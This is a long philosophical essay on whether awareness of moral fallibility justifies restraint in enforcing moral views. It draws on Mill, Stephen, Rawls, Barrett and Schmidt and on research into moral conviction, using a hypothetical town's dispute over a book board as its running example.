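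Moral progress lowers the estimate of present error, though hardly to zero. Western societies abandoned racial segregation, forced sterilisation and laws against homosexual acts mostly within living memory, and corrections that large and recent suggest that more errors remain. Similarly, a proofreader who catches half of the remaining misprints on each reading might find forty, then twenty, then ten, and still leave about ten in the text.

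Moral progress is also hard to detect, because a generation that measures it by how close earlier people came to its own views will always find that history has been moving in its direction. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky discusses the complaint that there is no reason to care what future generations think, since they will simply have different views. The complaint is fair if views merely drift. A change in views is better evidence of progress if it happened because people discovered that factual claims were false, noticed that they were applying a principle inconsistently, or heard for the first time from those whom a practice harmed.

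In their 2018 book on moral progress, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a reason to think that such progress is real but not secure. They focus on inclusion, the extension of moral standing to people outside one's own group and to some animals. On their theory, humans evolved to be flexible about inclusion. When life is safe and prosperous, people can include outsiders, but when people fear disease, attack or competition from other groups, they tend to shut outsiders out. If that is right, moral progress can reverse when conditions worsen, and later moral views are not necessarily more correct. The recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations fits this theory, although it may have other causes.

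### Contradictory certainties

Citing past errors as a reason to doubt present views seems circular. The list of past errors comes from judging the past by present views, so if those views are unreliable, the list is too.

The argument does not need to assume that today's views are correct. Suppose two generations are both certain of their answers to forty moral questions, and that they agree on thirty and contradict each other on ten. One generation is wrong on each of those ten, so together they have made at least ten errors. If the older generation made all ten, it was wrong at least a quarter of the time despite its certainty. If they made five each, both were wrong at least an eighth of the time. The younger generation can exempt itself only by showing that it is the better judge, and it cannot show this by insisting that its answers are right, because the older generation would have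 said the same.

The two answers must contradict each other, and China's birth limits of 1980 and 2021 might not. Agreement on the thirty questions doesn't prove the answers right, since both generations may be wrong about them.

The argument also requires that both generations can be right or wrong about morality. Williams writes for moral realists, who believe that moral questions have true answers independent of what anyone thinks. A commenter on a blog post with the same title as Williams's paper, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, objects that people in a hundred years may well judge the present harshly, but there is no "one true reference frame" from which to say that they are right.

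Full-blown relativism defeats the argument, but views much weaker than realism can support it. It is enough that there is some standard, other than present opinion, that a whole society can fail to meet. Some philosophers hold that moral truth is whatever people would agree to under fair conditions, and a whole society can be mistaken about that. Someone who thinks moral judgments express attitudes can still admit that some of their own attitudes rest on false beliefs or conflict with each other. For someone who gives even odds to realism and to the view that moral error is impossible, Williams's 54% falls to 27%, which is still high for something on the scale of slavery.

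### From the whole set to a single belief

If Hill's councillors accept that at least one of their fifteen convictions is probably false, it does not follow that they should be less sure of any particular one. The philosopher D. C. Makinson described a similar puzzle in 1965, in which a careful author believes every sentence in a long book but also writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Both attitudes are reasonable, because a small chance of error in each sentence adds up over a few thousand sentences. Williams's 46% is calculated from the 95% figures in the same way, so it is no reason to lower them.

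This greatly limits the use of the disjunctive argument against enforcement. If enforcing a truth does an amount of good G, and enforcing an error again does three times as much harm, a policy that is 95% likely to be right has an expected value of 0.95G − 0.05 × 3G, or 0.8G. Fifteen such policies have an expected value of 12G, even though at least one is more likely than not to be a mistake. The expected value is negative only if an error does more than nineteen times as much harm as a truth does good. A badly chosen list of library books would not do that much harm, though a catastrophe of the kind Williams has in mind might well do so.

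The inductive argument, by contrast, puts pressure on the 95% itself. If people who felt 95% sure of moral views like this one turned out to be right 70% of the time, then anyone who feels 95% sure now should be less confident, just as a forecaster should adjust their forecasts if it rains on only 70% of the days they give a 95% chance of rain. It is hard to decide, though, which views count as "like this one". *'But it will happen anyway'*, from Oxford's Practical Ethics, works through a narrow case. Many people have found new technologies morally repugnant that later generations saw nothing wrong with. Someone who now feels the same repugnance at a new invention can either suspect that they are making the same mistake or conclude that the accepted technologies were wrong after all. The record does not prove that the new repugnance is mistaken, but it may be enough to temper it.

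The belief that it is wrong to torture children for fun has no such record of error, so the doubt need not extend to it. Some moral beliefs have to be doubted less than others, because doubting them all equally would include doubting that people ought to act on the doubt. A post on Philosophical Disquisitions raises this objection to Williams's advice to speed up moral learning and make society more flexible. If any moral belief may be wrong, the beliefs behind this advice may be wrong too, and reformers who think otherwise are relying on some moral beliefs they do not doubt. The post's own candidate for a belief firm enough to rely on is that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.

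In the cases of eugenics, the Indian sterilisation quotas and the Berlin foster placements, the people harmed had little chance to object, and officials did not consult them. These cases suggest that a conviction probably deserves more suspicion if acting on it would harm people who cannot object than if it would harm only those who hold it.

### What the feeling of certainty is worth

A feeling of certainty is evidence for a view only if people have that feeling more often when they are right than when they are wrong. Stated as odds,

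odds of being right, given certainty = odds beforehand × (chance of feeling certain if right ÷ chance of feeling certain if wrong).

If the odds on a contested question start out even, learning that someone is certain doesn't change them when certainty is equally common among those who are right and those who are wrong. If certainty is twice as common among those who are right, the odds become two to one, or 67%, which is still below the 75% that Hill needed in the book-board example. Nobody can measure this ratio directly for contested moral questions, because there is no agreed set of right answers to check against. But psychologists have studied who feels certain, what traits and attitudes accompany the feeling, and whether opposing sides feel it equally.

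The psychologist Linda Skitka and others measure moral conviction by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research, including a pooled analysis of three studies covering 21 issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. The stronger people's moral conviction about an issue, the more they tended to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as applying everywhere (0.44). People could hold other attitudes just as strongly without seeing them as facts to the same degree.

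Moral conviction also makes people harder to correct. Most people drift towards the majority view in a group, but those with a moral conviction on the issue tend not to. In 2006 the U.S. Supreme Court let states decide whether to allow physician-assisted suicide. Morally convinced opponents thought the decision unfair and not binding, and morally convinced supporters thought it fair and binding, regardless of their earlier views of the Court. A later study found the same pattern after the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. In another experiment, people who had just read about a legal decision that offended their moral convictions were more likely to steal the pen that came with the questionnaire.

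In one study, participants who were sure that a criminal defendant was guilty thought his death equally fair whether he died after a proper trial or was killed by a vigilante. People on both the left and the right hold moral convictions, and an analysis of more than 39,000 cases found that these convictions predicted voting and activism equally well on both sides.

When two sides hold contradictory views and each experiences its own as plain fact, that experience cannot be a reliable sign of truth. People also resist correction more when they regard a belief as moral, so a false moral belief will survive evidence and argument that would change their minds on other subjects. But the same resistance helps people to stand alone when the majority is wrong, and an early critic of China's one-child policy like Liang Zhongtang probably needed some of it. Much of this research is correlational and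 relies on people's own reports of how strongly they regard their attitudes as moral.

People also expect others to come to agree with them. *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017) reports six studies that asked people for their own views and for their predictions about other people's. The first study surveyed 254 Americans. Among those who wanted easier access to abortion, 91% predicted that most Americans would agree with them in twenty years. Among those who wanted access to be harder, 53% predicted that most Americans would agree with them. The effect appeared on all nine topics in the study, including climate change, party loyalty and basketball. In the second study, Trump's supporters guessed that 49% of the other participants supported him and that 57% would a year later, while his detractors guessed 37% and 29%.

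A survey in four countries found the same tendency in Britain, China and Japan, but not reliably in the Netherlands. In an experiment about mobile phones, some participants wrote a few sentences on why a sensible person might prefer their own type of phone, and others wrote about the rival type. Of the first group, 85% predicted that their own type would be more popular in five years, compared with 70% of the second. Thinking of a preference as objectively right seems to make people expect others to come to see it that way, and people regard moral convictions as objective more readily than any other attitudes.

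This affects the transfer argument as well as the error argument. A Hill councillor who expects the whole town to agree with Hill in twenty years has little reason to fear what River will do with the book board. Rogers and colleagues also sent fundraising emails to about 660,000 people on a Democratic mailing list. Half of the emails reported a poll showing the Democratic candidate for governor of Florida ahead, and the other half reported one showing him behind. The emails that showed him ahead drew 145 donations, compared with 196 for those that showed him behind. The experiment concerned one election rather than people's moral views, but the result is consistent with Rogers and colleagues' worry that people who expect to win will be less careful to guard against losing.

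Luke and Westberg (2022) suggest that partisans find it hard to imagine changing their minds because admitting that their party will hold a different view in future means admitting that it is wrong now or will be wrong then. Dolan (2022), in *New study indicates that future certainty has meaningful and potentially dangerous consequences*, reports research that links feeling certain about society's future to being worse at seeking information. This would fit with certainty making people stop looking, but it does not show which causes which.

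People also tend to think they are more moral than others. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked Americans to rate themselves and the average person on thirty traits, ten of them moral. On a scale of one to seven, participants gave themselves 5.93 for honesty and the average person 4.44. For being prejudiced, they gave themselves 2.12 and the average person 3.78.

Some gap of this kind is reasonable, because people know less about strangers and may cautiously give them middling scores. Tappin and McKay therefore worked out how large a gap caution could justify. Nearly everyone described themselves as honest and fair, so each participant's own answers were a good guide to what others would say about themselves, but participants made little use of this when they judged the average person. By this measure, 243 of the 270 participants (90%) irrationally inflated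 their moral qualities, compared with 81% for traits such as competence and 50% for sociability.

That study used other people's self-ratings as its standard, so it shows that people trust their own good opinion of their morals but discount other people's good opinions of themselves. It does not show that anyone is less moral than they think, and rating oneself honest is different from being right about abortion. In a follow-up, *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay used economic games, in which participants' choices have consequences for other players. Studies of whether people who feel morally superior also behave better have had mixed results, according to *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*. In one, the feeling was unrelated to trust or trustworthiness in such games, but in another, people behaved more morally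 just after criticising someone else.

A newer study comes closer to moral views. In *On being better than average in values*, Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) asked 993 people in the United States, China and Malaysia how important various values were to them and to most other people. For each value, the researchers divided participants into three groups by how much they cared about it. Those who cared most rated the value as more important to themselves than to others in 27 of 30 comparisons. The result held among 363 Americans who answered the two sets of questions ten weeks apart.

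Part of this is real, since the third of people who care most about kindness do care about it more than average. The averages for whole samples are a better test. Americans scored themselves 5.06 out of 6 for benevolence and most other people 4.54, but Malaysians scored themselves 4.81 and others 4.80. In all three countries, though, people thought others cared much more about power than they did themselves. That belief could do much harm in politics, because each side will tend to think that it wants power only to do good and that its opponents want power for its own sake. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance.

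### Disagreement between equals

Disagreement among people alive today may be a better reason for doubt than the moral errors of past generations. A Roman slaveholder knew much less than a modern citizen does, but Hill and River live in the same town, read the same studies and include equally intelligent people. Since the 2000s, philosophers have debated whether people should become less confident when they learn that an epistemic peer, someone equally informed and capable, disagrees with them.

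David Christensen's best-known example, from 2007, is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at this sort of sum each work out in their heads what each person at the table owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that the first friend should now be no more confident of $43 than of $45, even if $43 is correct, since nothing apart from the disputed sum favours either of them. Adam Elga put the idea as a general rule in the same year. Your confidence after a disagreement should match how likely you thought, before considering the question, you would be to be right if you and this person disagreed about it. If you thought 50%, you should now be 50% confident in your answer.

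The rule seems to seriously undermine moral convictions. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that a belief is not knowledge if someone denies it and the believer has no more reason to think that person mistaken than to think themselves mistaken. A great many beliefs about contested moral questions meet that condition. Morality also lacks the kind of check that settles arguments about arithmetic or the weather. Hill and River have nothing like the friends' calculator that both would accept.

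Elga thought his rule did not require people to give up their views on questions like abortion. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related matters, such as whether a fetus is a person and whether there is a God. So a person who sets aside the question of abortion still has reasons to think the other side less reliable, and need not treat its members as peers. This argument lets people keep their moral convictions, but River's and Hill's voters can both use it to discount each other, and both sides will end up as confident as they were before. The argument also applies less well to people who agree on almost everything except one question, as members of the same congregation or political party often do.

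David Enoch replied more directly in 2010. He argued that people cannot treat themselves as just one more measuring instrument, because they have to use their existing beliefs to judge whom to trust and who counts as a peer. Suppose a Hill councillor has examined the evidence and concluded that a certain book harms children, and a River councillor of equal ability denies it. To the Hill councillor, the River councillor has made a mistake, which is some reason to think them less reliable on the subject. The reason is that the belief is true as far as the Hill councillor can tell, not that it belongs to Hill. Enoch accepts that disagreement should often lower confidence, and denies only that peers must always move to the midpoint between their views.

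Elga had already raised a difficulty for this kind of view. Two critics of equal standing might disagree about a hundred films without anyone ever checking who was right. If each may count every disagreement as the other's mistake, each will end up with apparent proof of being a far better critic, though neither has learned anything about who is better. Enoch's reply is most convincing when the believer can point to particular reasons the other person overlooked, and much less so when both sides have heard all of each other's reasons, as they have after decades of argument about abortion.

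A majority does not settle the matter either. If Hill has 6,000 voters and River has 5,000, Hill's extra thousand votes are not a thousand independent judgements, because most of its voters learned their views from the same churches, newspapers and families. The same problem arose with the fifteen questions, since judgements that share a source tend to go wrong together. One person who grew up in Hill and came to agree with River after studying the question may be better evidence for River's view than a few hundred people who always held it.

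## Whether being fallible is a reason not to enforce

Suppose history, psychology and disagreement have lowered a Hill councillor's confidence that frank books harm children from 90% to 65%. That alone does not mean the councillor should vote against the book board. Doctors prescribe drugs and civil courts award damages with no more certainty than that. An argument from doubt to restraint needs a further premise, and John Stuart Mill made the best-known attempt to supply one.

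### Mill on infallibility

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, which defends the freedom to express opinions, Mill claims that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". A censor who bans an opinion as false may be mistaken, and the ban stops everyone else from finding out. Mill accepted that people could feel sure that an opinion was false. He objected to "the undertaking to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the other side, even when the censor was defending beliefs that Mill shared. He thought this held however many people agreed with the censor, and he wrote that "the best government has no more title" to the power to silence opinions "than the worst".

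Mill's most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whose *Meditations* people still read for moral guidance. Mill thought him the best and most enlightened man of his age, and closer to Christ's teaching than nearly all the Christian kings who came later. Yet Marcus Aurelius authorised the persecution of Christians. He believed that reverence for the old gods held a failing society together and that the new religion would dissolve it, so he thought it his duty to suppress it. Mill advises that nobody should punish opinions unless they are confident that they are wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

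Mill chose the example of Marcus Aurelius, under whom Christians were persecuted, with his Victorian Christian readers in mind. They could not say that the emperor had been right, and every reason they might give for punishing atheists was a reason he had for punishing Christians. The case is weak evidence of how often wise rulers go wrong, because it is a single error from a reign of nineteen years, and historians now doubt how far the emperor himself ordered the persecutions, which were mostly local. It does show that a wise and well-meaning ruler can make a grave mistake. Mill also denied that such mistakes correct themselves, and called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. By his count the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and its opponents put it down every time.

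Mill then raises the obvious objection to his own argument. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. People who refused to act on any opinion that might be wrong would never act at all. The objector therefore asks why forbidding a harmful doctrine should be different from anything else a government does on its best judgement.

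Mill replies that punishing criticism differs from other decisions a government might get wrong because it destroys the means of discovering the mistake. If a council raises taxes based on a doubtful forecast, critics can publish a better one and the next council can lower the taxes. But if the council punishes people for criticising the forecast, it may never learn that it was wrong. Mill thinks we are entitled to act on a belief only if others are free to contradict it.

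Some invented figures show how this works. Say that a belief is 70% likely to be true. If it is false, ten years of open argument will expose it in 80% of cases. If it is true, critics will still manage to discredit it in 10% of cases. A belief that has survived the ten years is then true with a probability of

0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 91%.

If the government bans criticism, the belief will survive whether it is true or false, so its survival is no evidence that it is true and the figure stays at 70%. That is short of the 75% bar in the book-board example, which the belief would clear after open argument. Mill's own illustration was Newton's physics, which people could trust so completely only because anyone was free to question it. Half a century later Einstein questioned it, and it turned out to be slightly wrong.

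Some censors claim to be protecting useful beliefs rather than true ones. Mill answers that the usefulness of a belief is as open to dispute as its truth. Mill's answer is relevant to the book board because Hill says only that the novels do harm, not that they are false.

Mill's summary in *On Liberty* lists four reasons not to silence an opinion. The opinion may be true, or it may be partly true. Even a wholly true belief becomes a mere prejudice if nobody contests it, and in time it loses its meaning and its influence on how people behave. The last two reasons do not depend on fallibility, since they would apply even to an infallible censor.

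### Stephen's attack

The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen admired Mill's *On Liberty* when it appeared, but he changed his mind, partly because of two and a half years in the government of British India. He answered Mill in articles in the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London newspaper, between November 1872 and January 1873, and turned them into a book, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*. He held that human life is too complicated for one simple principle about when to use force.

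Mill wrote that nobody can have any rational assurance of being right unless others are free to contradict them. Stephen replied that he could be perfectly sure London Bridge existed even if the law forbade people to deny it. He also pointed out that the law silences some statements without judging them false, and so without any claim to infallibility. For example, a court may punish a newspaper for revealing that a respectable old man led an immoral life in his youth, while accepting that the story is true.

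Stephen was right that Mill's wording was too sweeping, but neither point helps the book board much. Anyone can check that London Bridge exists by walking across it, regardless of the law. It is harder to find out whether a novel corrupts children, because people have to argue about it and see how its readers turn out, and removing the novel interferes with both. In the newspaper case, the court has judged that the story does more harm than good, but that judgement may be mistaken too, so people need to be free to dispute it.

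Mill's examples also included the crucifixion of Jesus, whom sincere and respectable men condemned as a blasphemer. Stephen argued that Pontius Pilate, the Roman governor, had a duty to keep the peace in Palestine, and was right to crucify Jesus if he believed in good faith and on reasonable grounds that this was necessary to keep it. The old encyclopedia entry *Pontius Pilate* calls this conclusion somewhat paradoxical. The conclusion follows from Stephen's view that rulers must act on their best judgement, but Marcus Aurelius and many other persecutors would probably pass the same test.

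Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* explains that Stephen valued liberty as a means to the well-being of society, so its advantages and disadvantages had to be compared in each case. He thought compulsion wrong if its aim was bad, if it would not achieve the aim, or if it would do too much harm. A careful government applying that standard would pass few moral laws. Stephen wanted both the law and public opinion to respect privacy scrupulously, and he compared regulating family life and friendship by law to removing an eyelash from someone's eye with a pair of tongs.

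A problem with Stephen's test is that the people who apply it usually already want to use compulsion. Indian officials in 1976 believed their aim was good and took the number of sterilisations as proof that their methods worked. Their government had also censored the newspapers that might have reported otherwise. Mill's reply explains this failure better than Stephen's test does.

Stephen also denied that free discussion tends to lead to truth. The two men were closer on this than they seemed, since Mill thought people were no more zealous for truth than for error. Mill believed truth's one real advantage is that people will keep rediscovering it until it comes to light at a time when nobody can suppress it.

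Later philosophers have tended to dismiss Mill's claim about infallibility. Haworth (2007), in *On Mill, Infallibility, and Freedom of Expression*, accepts that many objections can be made to it but argues that they do not defeat its core anti-authoritarian thesis. That thesis is presumably Mill's remark that those who suppress an opinion have no authority to decide the question for all mankind. A censor can claim that authority without claiming to be infallible, so the London Bridge and newspaper examples do not refute the thesis. However, the argument then depends on who has the right to decide rather than on how likely anyone is to be wrong.

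Greg Lukianoff, president of the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues more directly from fallibility. He says that people are wholly wrong, partly wrong or wholly right, and that free speech helps them in each case. These arguments will not convince every censor. As the philosopher David Lewis objected, an inquisitor who believes that heresy leads to damnation will think the benefits of debate trivial by comparison.

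### From speech to conduct

Mill's reply to the objection about taxes also limits his argument. If the freedom to contradict a belief justifies acting on it, a government that leaves its critics free may act on its moral beliefs. Between the Wolfenden report of 1957 and the change in the law ten years later, British reformers argued in print and in Parliament that homosexual acts should not be a crime, while the courts kept punishing men for them. The government had not assumed infallibility on this question in Mill's sense.

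Justice Holmes appealed to fallibility in 1919 to defend dissenting leaflets, yet in 1927 he let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck. These results are consistent if fallibility protects only discussion. Critics of eugenics could say what they liked, but the majority could act on its own view until the critics persuaded enough people to form a new majority. Anyone who thinks fallibility should also have protected Buck needs more than Mill's argument against silencing opinions.

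In the next chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argued that human fallibility is a reason to protect ways of living as well as opinions. This requires a further premise, that people learn what is good partly by watching others try it, in what Mill called experiments of living. If so, banning a practice deprives people of evidence much as censorship does, because nobody can see how the forbidden way of life would have turned out.

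The county in Shanxi that China's government exempted from the one-child rule is an unusually clear example of how an exemption can produce evidence against a rule. Families there could have two children from the mid-1980s, yet by 2000 the county's population had grown more slowly than the country's. Nobody could have known this without the exemption. The government still kept the one-child rule for another fifteen years, so such evidence doesn't guarantee that a government will correct its policy.

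Some experiments hurt people who never agreed to take part. The West Berlin foster placements were a sort of experiment of living, and Germans learned from them through harm done to the boys. Mill's harm principle should separate such cases from harmless ones, but it is hard to apply when people disagree about who counts as a victim. Sterilisation shows another difference between conduct and opinion. A government can lift a ban on a book, but most of the people whom Virginia and India sterilised could never have children afterwards, even if public opinion changed.

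Mill and Stephen also disagreed about social pressure, though both thought it more powerful than the law. Mill wrote that excluding people from earning a living because of their opinions was as bad as imprisoning them. Stephen welcomed the pressure because he thought morality consists largely of the fear of other people's disapproval, and that without that fear most people would drift into idleness. If he was right, forbidding people to show disapproval would come close to abolishing morality. But a society can protect people's jobs and still leave their neighbours free to criticise them, which preserves most of the pressure Stephen valued.

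### Why doubt alone is not enough

Doubt about how to act counts against inaction as well as action. A councillor who may be wrong to remove a book may also be wrong to leave it on the shelf. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, call it a moral false positive when a government enforces an unjustified law, and a moral false negative when it fails to enforce a justified one. Parliament's delay in restricting child labour in the mills was a false negative. A government that enforces fewer laws will commit fewer false positives but more false negatives. Doubt therefore supports restraint only if there is reason to think wrongful enforcement is worse, or more likely, than wrongful inaction.

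People who are certain of their moral views can also choose not to enforce them. In *On Compromise* (1874), John Morley, an admirer of Mill, held that people who believe themselves infallible need not be intolerant. A church can be certain of its creed and still think it wrong to force the creed on anyone.

Elizabeth Harman (2015) goes further in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty* and denies that people's moral doubts affect what they ought to do at all. Harman considers someone who believes that an act is required but suspects that it may be deeply wrong. If the act is in fact required, they should do it, despite the risk. Otherwise, Harman argues, holding a false moral view would excuse people for acting on it. On this view, if Hill is right that the town must remove the books, the councillor should vote to remove them, however uncertain they feel.

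In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) replies that a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty can avoid that consequence. One way is to distinguish what is right from what it makes sense to do when nobody knows what is right. A doctor who prescribes the drug most likely to cure a patient has acted sensibly even if the patient turns out to be allergic to it.

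That distinction matters especially when a town is choosing rules for its council. "Enforce the true morality" is useless as an instruction, because Hill and River would both believe they were following it. The town needs a rule that works tolerably well when applied by people who are sometimes wrong without knowing it. Harman's argument concerns what an individual should do and does not supply such a rule.

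### Reasons that other people can assess

In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), the philosopher Brian Barry argued that no view of what makes a human life good is certain enough to justify imposing it on people who reject it. His evidence was that the followers of each view have long failed to convince everyone else. Barry called his position scepticism, but it still allows people to hold a view and live by it.

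Barry also relies on the premise that people must be nearly certain of a view to be justified in imposing it, though not to be justified in holding it. Criminal courts apply a similar standard, convicting only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the law treats punishing an innocent person as worse than releasing a guilty one.

But Barry also wanted the state to enforce principles of justice. His critics, as Barrett and Schmidt note, reply that these principles are no more certain than views about the good life. People disagree about fair taxation as stubbornly as they do about sex. If governments also had to be nearly certain before they taxed people, they could hardly do anything. If they don't, something other than doubt must explain why Hill's view of books has to meet a stricter standard than River's view of taxes.

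In a 1987 article, Thomas Nagel argued that someone may be fully justified in believing something and still not be justified in using the power of the state because of it. A government may think it is enforcing the truth, but to the people who disagree, it is enforcing what its members happen to believe. Nagel therefore required those who use force to offer reasons that others can examine and judge for themselves, and to be able to explain why others disagree without just repeating that they are wrong. A Hill councillor who relies on a study of young readers could meet this requirement, but one who relies on a private revelation could not. Nagel's case for restraint doesn't ask people to doubt their views. It depends on a moral premise about what people owe to those they coerce.

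Joseph Raz answered in 1990 that nobody can set aside what they believe to be true in this way, because to believe something is to believe that it is true. If the councillor's reasons are good enough to justify believing that the books do harm, there is no higher standard for them to meet before the councillor acts. If nobody else could assess those reasons even in principle, they are probably not good enough to justify the belief either. Barry made the related objection that people cannot consistently be certain of a view and also think it reasonable for others to reject it. Nagel later gave up the idea that a special standard of knowledge for politics could solve the problem.

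Raz was right that councillors cannot stop believing things when they take their seats. But people sometimes refuse to use a belief as a ground for exercising power. A judge sitting without a jury may have read an unlawfully obtained confession and be certain that the defendant is guilty, but must still acquit if the lawful evidence is too weak. The rule exists because judges who could convict on whatever they privately believed would do more harm over many judges and cases.

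A similar argument can justify restraint in politics without requiring anyone to pretend that their beliefs are less than true. It adds the premise that restricting everyone who will hold the power does more good than trusting each of them to judge well. Raz himself thought morality itself calls for wide toleration, because it is valuable for people to live lives of their own choosing.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls explained why honest and intelligent people go on disagreeing about morality. He called the causes the burdens of judgment. The evidence on hard questions is complex and conflicting, and people who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague, people's experience affects how they assess evidence, and both sides often have strong considerations in their favor. No society has room for every value, so people have to choose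 between them. Hill and River can agree that children need protection and that books widen their minds, and still disagree about a particular novel for any of these reasons.

This argument is not meant to make anyone less sure of their own views. Lister (2008), in *The Missing History of Political Liberalism*, explains that scepticism would conflict with many of the religious and moral doctrines whose followers Rawls hoped would agree on a conception of justice. Earlier writers had often drawn the sceptical conclusion. Montaigne took the endless disagreement among philosophers as evidence that human reason is weak, and a character in Hume's *Dialogues* thought suspending judgement was the only reasonable course in religion.

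Rawls's theory relies on people's willingness to cooperate where the error argument relies on doubt. A reasonable person, as he defines the term, accepts the consequences of the burdens of judgment (the sources of reasonable disagreement) and is willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. Someone who thinks saving souls matters more than fair terms could agree with everything Rawls wrote about the sources of disagreement and still want to enforce their religion. Rawls would call this person unreasonable, but that only describes the disagreement and gives them no reason to change their mind.

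He also applied his requirement only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, though he thought it desirable to settle other political questions the same way. It is therefore unclear whether the requirement would forbid a book board. The philosopher Jonathan Quong extends it to all laws.

### Hedging between moral views

Barrett and Schmidt look for a way to argue from moral doubt to restraint in enforcement without assuming a particular theory of fairness. They start from the public justification principle, which prohibits governments from enforcing a law unless it can be justified to every reasonable person. They ask whether someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should want governments to follow that principle.

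They assume that someone unsure which moral theory is true should consider both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. Suppose someone is 60% confident that only consequences matter and 40% confident that killing is very wrong even when it has moderately good consequences. That person should not kill to make things slightly better, because a 40% chance of doing something terrible outweighs a 60% chance of passing up a small improvement.

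The simplest argument for the principle is that a law to which no reasonable person objects is the safest kind to enforce. Barrett and Schmidt find early forms of this argument in Rawls and Gerald Gaus and reject it because it counts only false positives. A government that enforced almost nothing would do well by that measure, however much harm resulted. In its place they offer four considerations:

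- If reasonable people think a law is wrong, there is a significant chance that they are right.
- Philosophers who think it disrespectful or divisive to enforce such laws may also be right, and no plausible theory holds that justifying a law to everyone is bad in itself.
- Many moral theories hold that coercion needs a special justification, and no plausible theory holds that failing to coerce is wrong in itself.
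- The standard can be low, so that a law passes if every reasonable person thinks it better than nothing. A law that fails even this standard is one that some reasonable people think very bad.

They illustrate the last point with two reasonable people who rate four options as great, acceptable or disastrous. The table puts invented numbers on the ratings: 5 for great, 2 for acceptable and −10 for disastrous.

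| Option | Value if Person 1 is right | Value if Person 2 is right | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Law 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Law 2 | 5 | −10 | −2.5 |
| Law 3 | −10 | 5 | −2.5 |

Law 1 is the only option that both people can accept. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should probably choose it, even though it is certainly not the best option. Law 2 becomes the better choice only if Person 1 is more than 80% likely to be right. In the town with the book board, Law 1 might be a library card that lets parents limit what their own children borrow.

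With these numbers, a councillor who is 95% sure should still impose Law 2, so the argument against enforcement depends largely on whose uncertainty counts. If it is each person's actual uncertainty, the argument does not show that this councillor should refrain. If it is the uncertainty a rational person would have, someone has to show that 95% is too high, and the evidence about moral certainty gives some support for that. A third option is to assign degrees of confidence to the town as a whole, but Barrett and Schmidt leave open how to combine its members' beliefs and whose beliefs to include. Hill's voters would probably object to a method that gave River's beliefs equal weight.

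The principle can also have very bad results when people disagree about who matters morally. A tax on meat might prevent an enormous amount of animal suffering, but some reasonable people would reject it because they think animals have no moral status. Barrett and Schmidt argue that even someone with only 5% confidence that factory farming is wrong should regard it as disastrous in expectation, because it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. Laws that protect people in the distant future raise the same difficulty.

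They therefore conclude that the principle is weighty but that governments may override it when the moral stakes are high enough. It carries more weight when reasonable people object to a law in greater numbers or more strongly. This position is more defensible than an absolute ban, but movements that want to enforce their morality usually think the stakes are very high, so many could claim the exception. Hill's councillors could say they are protecting children, and opponents of abortion could say they are preventing murder.

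### Applying the rule to itself

A rule against enforcing one side's morality faces the objection that it is a moral view too. The philosopher Steven Wall asked in a 2002 article whether public justification is self-defeating. In the terms used here, the problem is this:

1. Nobody may enforce a moral view that some reasonable people reject.
2. Some reasonable people reject statement 1.
3. Therefore nobody may enforce statement 1.

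The difficulty is practical as well as logical. If Hill's council creates a book board despite the rule, a court may have to order the council to abolish it and punish officials who refuse. Hill's voters would then be forced to live under other people's view of the proper limits of politics.

One reply denies statement 2 by defining reasonable people as those who accept the basic commitments of liberalism, as Quong does. Statement 1 then applies to itself without contradiction, because anyone who rejects it does not count as reasonable. But a church could likewise define reasonable people as those who accept its scriptures, and then announce that its laws are acceptable to every reasonable person. Without some independent reason for defining reasonable people as liberals do, the definition makes the rule consistent but gives the people it excludes no reason to obey the rule.

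Another reply is that the rule limits officials instead of telling citizens how to live. Hill's voters can still keep frank books from their own children and campaign against those books. The court's order binds only officials who are trying to restrict other people. This largely answers the charge of inconsistency, because statement 1 can apply to laws that impose a morality on citizens without applying to limits on the power to make such laws.

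Calling the rule a mere restraint on officials does not answer people who think that the conduct in question has a victim. For someone who believes that a fetus is a person, a state that does not forbid abortion leaves one person at the mercy of another. That is a serious disagreement about who matters.

Mill's theory meets its own standard more easily than theories that require everyone's agreement. He asked only that people be free to contradict the beliefs on which others act. His own belief in free discussion meets that condition, since Stephen was free to attack it at length in a London newspaper. Likewise, a town could prohibit book boards without assuming its own infallibility if it let anyone argue for them and provided a way to repeal the prohibition. But a town that created a book board and let everyone argue against it would be equally consistent, apart from what the board itself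 did to the books. Mill's reply therefore protects the rule from contradicting itself but gives little reason to prefer it.

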